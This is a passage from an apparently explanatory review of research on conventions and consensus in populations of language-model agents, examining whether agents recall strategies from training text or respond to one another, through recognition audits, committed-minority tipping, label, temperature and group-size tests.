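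A model may also have absorbed patterns of play from thousands of examples without being able to connect them to a theory, much as people follow rules of grammar they can't state. A small model that fails to name a coordination game may still have learned to repeat successful choices from text about such games. Neither passing nor failing a recognition test is therefore enough to establish whether a model is contaminated.

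### A wider audit of simulated societies

Recognition tests have since become part of a broader standard for this kind of research. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, proposed six requirements for experiments that use groups of language models to study human social behaviour:

- **Profile:** agents differ from one another in background, preferences or ways of thinking.
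- **Interaction:** agents really influence each other, and don't just react to statistics that the researcher has written into the prompt.
- **Memory:** agents carry information from one round to the next.
- **Minimal-Control:** the instructions don't steer agents towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** agents can't infer what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data on people, and not only with a theoretical model.

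To check for unawareness, the researchers showed models the instructions from published experiments and asked them to work out the purpose. In the paper's first version, GPT-4o and Qwen-3 each succeeded for 17 of 32 papers (53.1%). The 2026 revision covers 576 simulations from 350 papers and uses six models released that year, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. To count as aware, a model had to name the phenomenon under study and describe its mechanism accurately. Three language models judged the answers.

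The six models identified the experiment 65.2% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from about 60% to 72%. The average was 62.5% for simulations of the emergence of norms, institutions and culture, the category that includes conventions. The rise from 53.1% to 65.2% between the two versions isn't a trend, because they cover different sets of experiments. But current models can evidently work out what most of these experiments are for, at least when asked.

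Zhou and colleagues' prompt is even more leading than the critics' test. After the experiment's instructions, it tells the model to forget them, identify whether they replicate a social experiment, and name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". An agent playing the game isn't told that it is a research subject, so the 65.2% is probably higher than the rate at which agents would recognise an experiment unprompted.

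In a pilot review, 35 of 39 published papers broke at least one of the six requirements, as did 91.1% in the full review. The six models classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents too much, though their classifications agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

Zhou and colleagues then reran five published experiments, first as designed and then in a form that met the requirements.

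| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Replaced stated friendships and enmities with conversation | Share of balanced relationships fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages drifted from the original faster |
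| Herd effect | Replaced a list of other agents' answers with discussion | Agents followed the majority less |
| Growth of a social network | Replaced each agent's number of friends with impressions from conversation | A few agents still gathered far more friends than most |

The fake-news and telephone results concern obedience to instructions, so they have little bearing on recognition. The other three experiments violated the unawareness requirement, but in each, the clue that gave the experiment away was also information the agents used. For example, an agent that has to infer the majority's view from a discussion has less to conform to than one that sees a list of answers, whether or not it has read about conformity. The changes therefore can't show how much of the original result came from recognition.

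The models that took the recognition test also differ from those used in the reruns. For example, the 2026 models all identified the social-balance experiment, but the agents in its rerun were copies of Llama 3 70B. The herd-effect rerun used GPT-4o mini.

Two details suggest that what agents recognise doesn't always determine how they behave. The network pattern persisted after the researchers removed the clue, so it didn't depend on agents seeing a familiar set-up. In the social-balance study, agents who were friends with two mutual enemies typically remarked on the imbalance but stayed friends with both. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, they should have taken a side.

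None of the five reruns was a naming game. Zhou and colleagues also exempt studies that test only whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way, without using it as a stand-in for people. The convention experiment is partly a study of this kind. Its claims about how populations of Llama or Claude agents behave would hold even if the agents knew the literature, because that knowledge is part of the agents. Such knowledge would be more of a problem for its comparisons with human groups.

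### The comparison with economics students

People read social science too. Barrie and Törnberg write that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games, which they call a human form of data leakage. They connect this to the sociologist Anthony Giddens's argument that the concepts of social science enter the practices they describe and change them. Such a difference wouldn't by itself prove that studying economics caused it, because people who choose economics may already have been different.

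Suppose 24 economics students played the naming game. Their lectures might explain why they repeated names that had worked, but they would still have to find out from one another which name to use. If they all ended up with the same one, neither side in this dispute would have much reason to deny that it was a convention. However, the students would be the wrong participants for a study of how quickly people without training in economics agree.

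## Disturbing a population to see whether agents respond

A disturbance tests how agents play without asking them anything. An agent that is repeating a remembered outcome of lasting agreement should ignore the disturbance, while one that responds to its own record should change the name it uses after enough failed rounds. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran this test in 2025 by adding committed agents to populations that already agreed, and in most cases the populations switched to the committed agents' name. This is good evidence against a recalled outcome but much weaker evidence against a recalled rule, because agents following a simple textbook rule would have switched too.

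### How many committed agents it took

The experiment used the names Q and M. M was the stronger name, meaning that populations starting with empty records settled on it more often. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's record with matches on one name, rather than waiting for the population to agree, and then introduced agents committed to the other. A takeover counted as complete once 95% of the last 3*N* interactions (72 in a population of 24) were matches. For three of the four models, this had to happen within 30 population rounds, or about 60 interactions per agent.

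| Model | Agents | Runs per experiment | Committed agents needed to overturn M (stronger) | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 10 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 10 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

It took more agents to overturn the stronger name than the weaker one in every model except Claude, which had also shown the weakest collective bias. Llama 3's numbers aren't directly comparable with the others' because its populations were twice as large and its agents' records covered three interactions instead of five.

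All of these thresholds are rough. Even if all ten runs end in a takeover, the true chance of a takeover could be as low as 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. With three runs out of three, it could be as low as 37%.

In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the tipping points match predictions from human experiments and theoretical models. This is a generous reading, because only three of the eight thresholds, two of them Claude's, fall inside the 10% to 40% theoretical range they cite. But their main argument doesn't depend on the match. Agents acting out a script that ended on a predetermined name would have ignored the committed agents, whereas these agents responded to them.

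The agents seem unlikely to have been reciting the tipping-point experiments, though these are probably in the training text as well. An agent can't see how large the committed group is. With five committed agents out of 24, an ordinary agent meets one of them in 22% of its interactions, and with six, in 26%. Over a record of five interactions, that is an average of 1.1 meetings versus 1.3, so an agent that had memorised the 25% threshold couldn't tell when to give in. Agents relying on a memorised 25% also wouldn't produce thresholds anywhere from zero to 67%.

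The reply also argues that agents executing a known optimal strategy would have kept the winning name. Claude's result bears this out. With five agents committed to Q and everyone else on M, an ordinary agent has 18 possible partners who play M and five who play Q. Staying with M is worth

(18 × 100 − 5 × 50) / 23 ≈ 67 points per interaction,

while switching alone to Q is worth about −17. The Claude agents gave up M anyway. They evidently weren't choosing the best reply to the whole population, which the prompt never mentions, and were reacting to whatever their recent partners had done.

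Llama 2 erred in the opposite direction. If it took 16 committed agents to overturn M, then a population with 15 did not switch to Q within 30 rounds, even though an ordinary agent would have earned about 2 points per interaction by staying with M and 48 by switching. A reciting agent would behave much like this, but a slow response or a strong pull towards M would produce the same result.

### Populations that switched on their own

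The zero in the table means that Llama 3.1 populations gave up Q without any committed agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues checked this separately by starting populations in complete agreement and adding no committed agents, with three to ten runs per model. Populations of the other three models kept whichever name they started with. Llama 3.1 populations kept M, with minor fluctuations, but switched from Q to M immediately.

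The choices of single Llama 3.1 agents suggest how this happens. After two matches on Q, an agent still played M 1.1% of the time, whereas after two matches on M it played Q only 0.1% of the time. A population of 24 makes 48 choices per round, so a rate of 1.1% would produce a stray M about every other round. The partner then has a failed round in its record, and these agents followed a partner to M more readily than to Q. (The rates for a full record of five matches may be different.)

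According to the reply, these reversals directly challenge the data-leakage explanation. They do contradict the idea that agents keep to an agreement because they have read that conventions last, but they are rather poor evidence that agents respond to one another. The population left Q even though every record contained only successes with Q, which is what agents with a built-in bias towards M would do. The agents also hadn't formed the convention they abandoned. The researchers had written it into the agents' records, and none of the 40 Llama 3.1 populations that started with empty records had settled on Q. A better sign of responsiveness in this model is that ten agents committed to Q could move the population away from M.

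Spontaneous reversals also occur with conventions other than Q and M. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of 10,000 agents, drawing each choice from stored probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. They ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents and defined the threshold as the smallest share that produced a takeover in at least half of them. Llama 3.1 populations switched from "short" to "tall" with no committed agents, whether agents mixed freely or met only a few fixed partners. They also switched from "her" to "his", but only when partners were fixed.

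Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report more extreme cases in *Indirect tipping*, which tested four open models with eight words for emotions. They calculated thresholds for very large populations whose agents remember three interactions. In populations of a DeepSeek model, one word gave way to another spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could reverse the change. Agents of the same model gave up a different word when 3% of the population pushed an alternative, while the opposite change took more than 63%. Preferences between particular words would explain these differences. A general memory that conventions last could explain the first result alone, but neither that nor a memory that conventions tip would make agents immovable on one word and easily moved on another.

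### A population that copies the last partner

The following calculation, which is not from any of the studies, illustrates what a successful minority proves. Suppose every agent repeats the name it just used if that name matched its partner's, and otherwise takes the partner's name. Llama 3.1 agents came close to this rule after one interaction. On its own, the rule keeps a divided population divided, because mismatched agents just swap names.

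Now commit one agent to M and let everyone else start on Q.

| Who meets | What happens | Number of agents about to play Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary agents with the same name | Both keep it | Unchanged |
| Two ordinary agents with different names | They exchange names | Unchanged |
| The committed agent and an agent on M | Both keep M | Unchanged |
| The committed agent and an agent on Q | The ordinary agent takes M, and the committed agent ignores Q | Falls by one |

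No meeting ever adds a Q, so the number can only go down. Given time, everyone plays M.

The time is easy to work out. With *c* committed agents among *N*, and *q* ordinary agents about to play Q, a randomly drawn pair turns one of them with probability *cq* / [*N*(*N* − 1)/2]. Adding up the expected waits until *q* reaches zero and converting them to population rounds gives an average of

*T* = (*N* − 1)/(2*c*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* − *c*)) rounds.

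In a population of 24, one committed agent needs about 43 rounds, two need 21, and five need eight. A single agent would therefore usually miss the experiment's 30-round deadline, while two would usually meet it.

So a population of agents that had memorised only this rule would give in to a minority, and more easily than the Claude or Llama 2 populations did. The reply is right that a successful minority shows behaviour that depends on context, which is evidence against the agents recalling an outcome. But they could still be recalling a rule, because a rule learned from text can also depend on context.

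The copying rule gets several things wrong. It has no tipping point, because any committed group eventually wins, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues report that populations below the threshold settled into a mixture of names. Over 30 rounds, a slow takeover could look like a settled mixture. That mistake is much less likely in the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, which could run for up to 100,000 rounds. By the formula above, one committed agent among 10,000 copiers would convert everybody in about 49,000 rounds. Freely mixing populations based on GPT-4o instead had median thresholds of 16.6% for overturning the stronger word of a pair and 10.2% for the weaker, which is more than a thousand agents in either case.

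### What a longer memory changes

Under the copying rule, only the last interaction matters. An agent that has just failed after four successes acts the same way as one that has failed five times in a row. Real agents consider more of their history, and Passaro and colleagues note that consensus among language agents depends on memory.

A small change to the rule brings memory in. Let each agent play whichever name most of its last three partners played. This is again an illustration, for a large population that mixes freely. Write *p* for the committed share and *y* for the chance that the next partner plays the committed name, M. An ordinary agent plays M if at least two of its last three partners did, which has probability 3*y*² − 2*y*³. When the population is no longer changing,

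*y* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(3*y*² − 2*y*³),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = *y*(1 − 2*y*) / [(1 − *y*)(1 + 2*y*)].

As *y* grows from zero, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of 1/9, at *y* = 1/4, and then falls back to zero. So for any committed share below 1/9, the population can settle with most agents still on Q. Above 1/9, about 11%, there is no such resting point, and M takes over. If agents go by their last five partners, the threshold rises to about 16.5%, or four agents in 24, which isn't far from Claude's five. As memory gets longer, the threshold approaches one half.

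This majority rule does not favour any particular name and covers only what a single player should do. Even so, a population following it would reach agreement, stay in agreement and have a tipping point that rises with memory length. A model could easily have absorbed advice like "do what most people have lately been doing" from text. The existence of a tipping point is therefore not enough to show whether the model recalled a rule or worked out its response for itself.

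Neither rule can explain the difference between names. Both treat Q and M identically, so overturning either name should take the same number of agents. Passaro and colleagues tested 44 combinations of model and word pair in freely mixing populations. The stronger word took a larger minority to displace in 34 of them, and four were ties. In Llama 3.1, the median thresholds were 23.7% for the stronger word and 0.2% for the weaker. The rules also can't explain the spontaneous reversals, because agents following either rule in a unanimous population would never play the other name.

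### The same agents in different circumstances

Stored probabilities also allow a cleaner comparison than runs with live models, because the simulated agents always respond to a given record in the same way. The influence of the model's training data therefore stays constant while the researchers change which agents meet.

Passaro and colleagues placed the agents on networks in which a few had many partners and about half had only four or five. The median threshold for overturning a convention was 2.6% when the committed agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when they occupied random positions, and 34.9% when they occupied the least-connected positions.

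Whether agreement formed at all could depend on the network. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus in freely mixing populations of 1,000 or more. When each agent kept the same four neighbours throughout, all the populations reached it. To test whether the fixed neighbours were responsible, the researchers kept the number of partners the same but reshuffled them before every interaction, and consensus disappeared again. If the agents had been acting out an ending in which everyone agrees, it's hard to see why consensus should depend on meeting the same four partners.

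The order and timing of pressure on a population can also determine which word it settles on. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues describe a population of Qwen agents that had agreed on one of three available words. A committed group pushing directly for a particular alternative had to make up 17% of the population to succeed. A group of 14% could succeed by briefly promoting the third word and then switching to its real target. If it switched too early, the population went back to the original word, and if it switched too late, the population settled on the third. The researchers found opportunities for this indirect approach in fewer than one in five of the transitions they examined.

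This is strong evidence that interaction determines the result. It does not show where the stored probabilities come from, since they would include any rule of play the model had learned from its training text.

### Measuring how strongly agents respond

Counting committed agents is an indirect way of measuring responsiveness, because the count mixes an agent's readiness to follow others with its preference for a name. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, separate the two, though for opinions and not for names. They told an agent which of two opinions each of the others held and asked which one it supported. Agents received no points for agreeing and kept no record of earlier rounds. If *m* is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance of choosing the first was close to

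*P*(*m*) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their lean towards the first opinion. This curve fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

In a made-up example where every other agent holds the second opinion (*m* = −1) and β = 3, an agent with a slight lean of *h* = 0.2 towards the first opinion picks it less than 1% of the time, while an agent with *h* = 1.2 picks it 77% of the time. Agents like the first can remain stuck with an opinion they would not otherwise favour, while agents like the second will return to the one they favour.

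De Marzo and colleagues also tested what happens when a disturbance ends. They started with 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B that preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the latter. The original agents switched to the latter and kept that preference after the stubborn agents were removed. With a pair of opinions about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents made no lasting difference. The agents had no memories of their own, so the change in the first population persisted only through the opinions they could see around them.

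A more direct measurement is the coupling gain that Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes in a preprint from June 2026. It too concerns opinions, which agents express as numbers from 0 to 100. Yang shows an agent a neighbour's opinion, changes that opinion while leaving everything else alone, and records the agent's new opinion each time. The coupling gain γ is the slope of the line relating the two:

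γ = change in the agent's opinion / change in the neighbour's stated opinion.

An agent with γ = 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with γ = 1 shifts its opinion by as much as its neighbour's changes. γ was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. If a neighbour's opinion rises by 20 points, the DeepSeek agent's rises by almost nine and the Claude agent's by three. Each value comes from 20 repetitions and has a 95% confidence interval less than 0.025 wide.

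The most useful control for the memorisation dispute replaced the neighbour with a number attributed to nobody. The response hardly changed. For DeepSeek, γ was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with a number; for Claude, it was 0.11 and 0.09. Yang concludes that the coupling gain measures how agents use evidence in general and isn't specifically social. Similarly, an agent in a naming game might be following its partner or just repeating letters from its prompt. One could test this by keeping the letters in the record and removing every mention of a partner.

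An agent's response to one neighbour also predicted group behaviour poorly. DeepSeek had the highest coupling gain, but its agents barely moved when several neighbours argued in ordinary prose, and groups of six stayed divided. Claude had the lowest coupling gain, yet its groups converged. Yang found that how far an agent moved in response to a group's written arguments did predict how divided groups would remain, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models. Committed-minority experiments avoid the problem because they measure the response within the game itself. However, Yang's groups had only six to ten agents and a few rounds of discussion.

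Yang also proposes a check on whether a consensus is real. The idea is to start groups from different average opinions *m*₀ and see where they finish. If agents simply average one another's views, the final average *m*\* should equal the starting one. If the model has a fixed opinion *a* of its own that pulls the group towards it with strength κ, then

*m*\* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*a*.

A plot of final against starting averages therefore has a slope of 1 − κ. A slope near one means the agents are averaging their opinions, and a slope near zero means the group ends up at the model's own opinion wherever it starts. On debatable subjects such as remote work, the four models Yang tested averaged faithfully. On whether the Earth is flat, Claude's slope was −0.07, and its groups finished 46 points below where they started.

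A result near the bottom of the scale could be an artefact of the scale's limits, so Yang repeated the check with facts whose answers lie away from both ends, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water. Groups of Qwen agents converged on the correct answer, 71, from starting values above and below it. DeepSeek and Gemini groups instead averaged their starting values.

The undisturbed naming populations allow a crude version of this check. Llama 3.1 populations ended on M whether everyone started on M or on Q, a slope of zero, so by Yang's standard their agreement on M reflects the model's own preference. Populations of the other three models kept whichever name they started with, a slope of one. But the check was designed for opinions that can take intermediate values, which a choice between two names does not allow. A proper version would start populations from many different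 mixtures of Q and M and look for the mixture at which the winning name changes. Even a slope of one would show only that the outcome followed from the starting position, which would also happen if every agent were applying a majority rule it had read about.

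## Varying wording, labels, temperature and group size

In the naming-game experiments, agents mostly still reached agreement when researchers changed the prompt or the set of letters. This suggests that they weren't agreeing only because a particular prompt or set of letters matched something the model had read. But it is only weak evidence about where the agents' behaviour comes from, because a model that had learned a general rule for matching games would also play the same way under new wording. The changes that altered the results are more informative. New labels changed how strongly populations favoured one name, and larger groups made the winner more predictable.

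### The same game in other words

Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote two alternative prompts to reduce the risk that agents were responding to examples in their training text. The original prompt gives the payoffs as two numbered rules and the past rounds as a data record. One alternative describes both in ordinary prose. The other uses bullet points under headings such as "Payoff Matrix", with a separate entry for each combination of moves. With the payoffs unchanged, populations of 24 Llama 3 agents choosing between two names still reached consensus and favoured one name with both alternatives.

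Word-for-word recall of one familiar prompt therefore can't explain the result, but a recalled rule still can. The bullet-point version may even make the game easier to recognise, because it uses "payoff matrix", the textbook term for a table of outcomes in game theory. (In that version, a player who fails to match also "loses -50 points", which is literally a gain, though a match still earns more.) A breakdown of consensus would have been hard to interpret too, because the model might have misread the new instructions.

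In the opinion experiments described earlier, Yang found that paraphrasing the prompt did not change the coupling gain. Replacing the neighbour's number with a written argument raised it from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.27 for DeepSeek. A result can therefore stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased and still depend on the form in which agents see one another's choices.

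In their follow-up study, Flint and colleagues made a change of this second kind to the naming game by letting agents give a brief reason for each choice and adding the reasons to the agents' records. Populations again developed preferences that their agents lacked at the start, and these preferences again grew with population size. It is still unknown whether populations also reverse their agents' preferences in this version.

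The follow-up also tested a symmetric payoff scheme and found the same general behaviour. This is expected of any agent trying to match its partner, because the best choice is the name the partner is most likely to play, whatever the sizes of the reward and penalty.

### What new labels change

For a stricter test of labels, Flint Ashery and colleagues used random six-character strings, such as "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6". They kept a pair only if the model's first choice between the two was almost even, which they measured by its Jensen-Shannon distance from a 50–50 split. This distance compares two probability distributions, *p* and *u*, with their midpoint *m*:

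*D* = √[½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *uᵢ* ln(*uᵢ*/*mᵢ*)].

If the model picks one string with probability ½ + ε and the other with ½ − ε, *D* is approximately ε/√2. The limit of 0.005 therefore caps ε at about 0.007, so each string's probability of being the first choice had to be between 49.3% and 50.7%. In a population of 24, a bias of that size puts one string ahead by at most a third of an agent on average, far less than the lead that typically arises by chance.

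Over 20 runs per pair, populations of Llama 3 agents still converged and favoured particular strings. The agents could not have learned from any published text that one of these strings usually wins. Their familiarity with the strings may still have mattered, because a language model processes an unusual string as a series of shorter pieces, some more common than others. The selection guarantees balance only while an agent's record is empty. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of 16 agents on fixed networks, includes a similar check for a strong initial preference among its symbols. Neither check would catch a preference that appears only after an interaction or two, as Llama 3.1's preference for M did.

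New labels also don't disguise the game, because the prompt still includes the rule that matching earns a reward and failing to match brings a penalty. A model can recognise a coordination game from that rule even if it has never seen the names.

The opposite change, which keeps a familiar game's appearance but alters its incentives, exposes recall better. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports such a test with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version with a known number of rounds, a self-interested player has a reason to betray its partner in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. The altered version made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B agents never betrayed their partners in the first nine rounds but did so in 32% of final rounds, although they gained nothing by it.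 Habits carried over from the standard game would explain this, but so might a misreading of the new payoffs. An equivalent test of the naming game would reward players for choosing different names, so agents that still converged on one name would be following a remembered pattern against their own interests.

Some labels can produce agreement with almost no interaction. The clearest case is Llama 3's overwhelming preference for "A", which the researchers measured in 480 first choices. If, for example, each agent picked "A" 90% of the time, two agents with no history would match at least 81% of the time, compared with about 4% if they chose evenly among the 26 letters. Because the 26-letter task included "A", it was probably easier than the standard ten-letter task, which left "A" out. Flint Ashery and colleagues nevertheless present the 26-letter runs as evidence that consensus survives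 a larger choice of names.

The results for the four pairs of names tested with Llama 3 are more useful because only the names changed. Three pairs ended 40–0, while F beat J by only 24 to 16. A 40–0 result implies a true winning rate of at least about 91%, whereas 24 out of 40 implies a rate between 45% and 74%. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice of names changed how strongly the populations favoured one of them. Neither a recalled outcome nor a recalled rule accounts for this or for the preference for M.

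Experimenters can also remove the effect of label preferences directly. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's. At each step, the program swapped the names of the two opinions with probability one half, so a mild preference for one name couldn't consistently favour either opinion. This worked for "k" and "z" but not for "yes" and "no", where the preference for "yes" was too strong. An agent that always answers "yes" supports each opinion half of the time, whatever the majority thinks.

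The same method could work in a naming game. The program would swap Q and M throughout the prompt on a random half of an agent's turns, then swap them back in the answer. After two mismatches, for example, Llama 3.1 agents chose the name their last partner had used 85% of the time when it was M and 45% of the time when it was Q. With the swaps, both figures would be about 65%. If populations still converged, a preference for particular names could not be the reason, but a recalled rule could be. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled only the order in which the prompt listed the names.

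### How temperature can create or hide agreement

The 2025 study used a single temperature, 0.5. Temperature affects both an agent's first choice and how it responds to its record, and it can make a population look more or less united than the model's underlying preferences would suggest.

The following example uses two invented agents. The first has no history and chooses one name 55% of the time at a temperature of 1. The second has seen only matches on one name and repeats that name 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The other figures follow from the temperature formula given earlier.

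| Temperature | Agent with no history picks the favoured name | Two such agents match | Agent repeats a name that has always worked | Two such agents match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 79.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 52.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 50.5% | 90.9% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 50.1% | 75.9% | 63.4% |

At a temperature of 0.1, agents that have never met choose the same name almost four times in five. At a temperature of 2, agents that all favour the same name match less than two-thirds of the time, well below the 95% or 98% that researchers require before they count a population as having agreed. The mismatches would then enter the agents' records and probably weaken the convention further.

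Whether an agent counts as unbiased also depends on the temperature. A pair of names that splits 50.7% to 49.3% at a temperature of 0.5 only just passes the Jensen-Shannon test, and the same pair would split about 57% to 43% at 0.05.

Varying the temperature is a good way to check that consensus doesn't depend on nearly deterministic answers, but it can't easily detect memorisation, because temperature changes how consistently a model gives its preferred answer, whether or not that preference comes from memorised text. Flint and colleagues report that the main findings of their follow-up held when they varied the temperature. De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial difference in how agents responded to the majority at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

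In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) examined temperature in more detail, testing 11 values from 0.05 to 2.0. Their populations had 50 to 150 agents and ran on three fairly small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 14B. Their game is closer to the minimal naming game than to the 2025 experiment. A program keeps each agent's word list and picks the speaker's word, and the language model acts only as the hearer. The model sees the hearer's list and the speaker's word, but no payoffs or past rounds, and answers yes or no. If it answers yes, both agents delete every other word. If it answers no, the hearer adds the word to its list unless it is already there.

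The model is asked whether to add the word to its list, but each answer has roughly the opposite effect to what the question implies. Mistral still behaved almost exactly like the hearer in the minimal naming game, while the other two models often didn't.

De Nobili and colleagues summarise each model with two rates. π is the probability of a yes when the word is already on the hearer's list, and φ is the probability of a yes when it isn't. In the minimal naming game, π = 1 and φ = 0. With only two words in circulation, let *u* be the share of agents holding only the first word minus the share holding only the second, and let *z* be the share holding both. Then

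d*u*/d*t* = (*z*/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)*u*.

A word's lead grows when 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Llama at a temperature of 2.0 had π of about 0.55 and, early on, φ of about 0.50. This made the expression about −0.35, so a word that got ahead tended to lose its lead. Later in the simulation, φ fell and the population could settle.

Temperature affected the models differently. Llama populations took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest, while Mistral populations took about the same time at every temperature. Phi-3 populations of 150 were slowest at the lowest temperature. At 0.05, the agents rejected about a quarter of the words they already had, accumulated lists of more than 30 words on average, and failed to agree within 175,000 interactions. At 2.0, their lists shrank to about one word within roughly 10,000 interactions.

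The paper is not entirely consistent about Phi-3. Its abstract reports that consensus always occurred, which doesn't fit the run at 0.05, and its fitted trend across group sizes suggests slower agreement at higher temperatures, though with large uncertainty. Still, the results are a good reason not to generalise from one temperature or one model. They have less bearing on memorised strategies, because the program produces much of the agreement itself by deleting words after every yes.

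### How outcomes change with group size

The 2025 study's largest populations, each with 200 Llama 3 agents, reached consensus in about as many population rounds as smaller ones. That is reassuring, but whether the winning name changes with group size is a better test. An agent's prompt doesn't mention the size of its group, so an agent with a given record should respond the same way in a population of ten or 10,000. If the winning name still depends on population size, the cause must lie in the interactions.

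Flint and colleagues made this the central question of their follow-up, which used four models and 11 pairs of words. They used stored probabilities to simulate populations of two to around 10,000 agents. Each simulation ran until the agents agreed or 1,000 population rounds had passed.

In every combination of model and word pair, one word won more often as the population grew, until it won every run that reached consensus. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" are typical.

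| Agents | Share of agreed runs ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The population size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" were predictable with just two agents, while Qwen populations choosing between "Black" and "White" still gave mixed results at about 10,000. Size could also change which option a population preferred. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more.

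Part of the explanation is that chance averages out in large groups. Suppose each agent makes one choice, with a 52% chance of picking the favoured word. With *N* agents, that word leads by 0.04*N* on average, with random variation of about √*N*. The favoured word is ahead roughly 58% of the time with 24 agents, 90% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. The same reasoning applies to small preferences that appear later in the game.

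The time taken to reach agreement fits this account. In small populations, an early chance lead for one word usually decided the result within a few rounds. Mid-sized populations sometimes stayed mixed for a long time before agreeing on either word. In large populations, nearly every run took about the same time and ended on the same word.

To predict what very large populations do, Flint and colleagues track the share of agents with each possible record. If *x*ₖ is the share with record *k*, then

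d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents that lose record *k* by interacting again. The second counts agents that acquire it, where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with record *i* moves to record *k* after meeting one with record *j*. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if agents whose records contain only matches on that word always repeat it. Whether it is stable depends on what happens after a few agents deviate.

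In the study's 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues give the rate at which such deviations grow or shrink for each word, and three cases show the possibilities:

- For Llama agents agreed on "straight", the rate is 0.255. Deviations grow by a factor of about *e*^0.255 ≈ 1.29 per interaction per agent, so the agreement falls apart. For "gay", the rate is −0.060, and small deviations die out.
- For GPT-4o, the rates are negative for both "White" and "African". Either agreement would last once established, but large populations that start with empty records always end up at "African".
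- For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", both rates are positive. Neither agreement can last, which is why large populations remained divided.

These results are hard to reconcile with a recalled outcome, because the stored responses are the same at every population size, yet size affects which word wins and how reliably. The results are compatible with a recalled rule, since the stored responses could include one. Greater predictability in larger groups isn't unique to language models. Flint and colleagues point out that the minimal naming game shows it too if its agents have a slight bias.

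The findings depend on the stored probabilities being accurate. To check them, the researchers had Phi-4 generate 1,000 answers for each of the 64 full records possible with three remembered interactions. For four of the 64, the answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. The researchers also compared live populations with simulated ones for three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, and the results agreed closely, but the largest populations were only simulated.

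### When agents can see the whole group

De Marzo and colleagues had earlier found a limit on the size of group that could reach agreement. Each of their agents received a list of all the other agents' opinions, but had no payoffs and no memory of earlier rounds. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

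For most models, the majority force β, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, weakened as the group grew. The following rough calculation shows why this matters. In a nearly unanimous group, an agent picks the minority opinion with probability of about *e*^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters is *N* times that, and full agreement becomes likely only when this number falls below one:

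*Ne*^(−2β) < 1, or β > ½ ln *N*.

Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but the actual force weakens as groups grow. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest workable group at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000 agents. Models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning tended to have higher limits. Difficulty reading long lists doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the models did about equally well at simple counting tasks with short and long lists.

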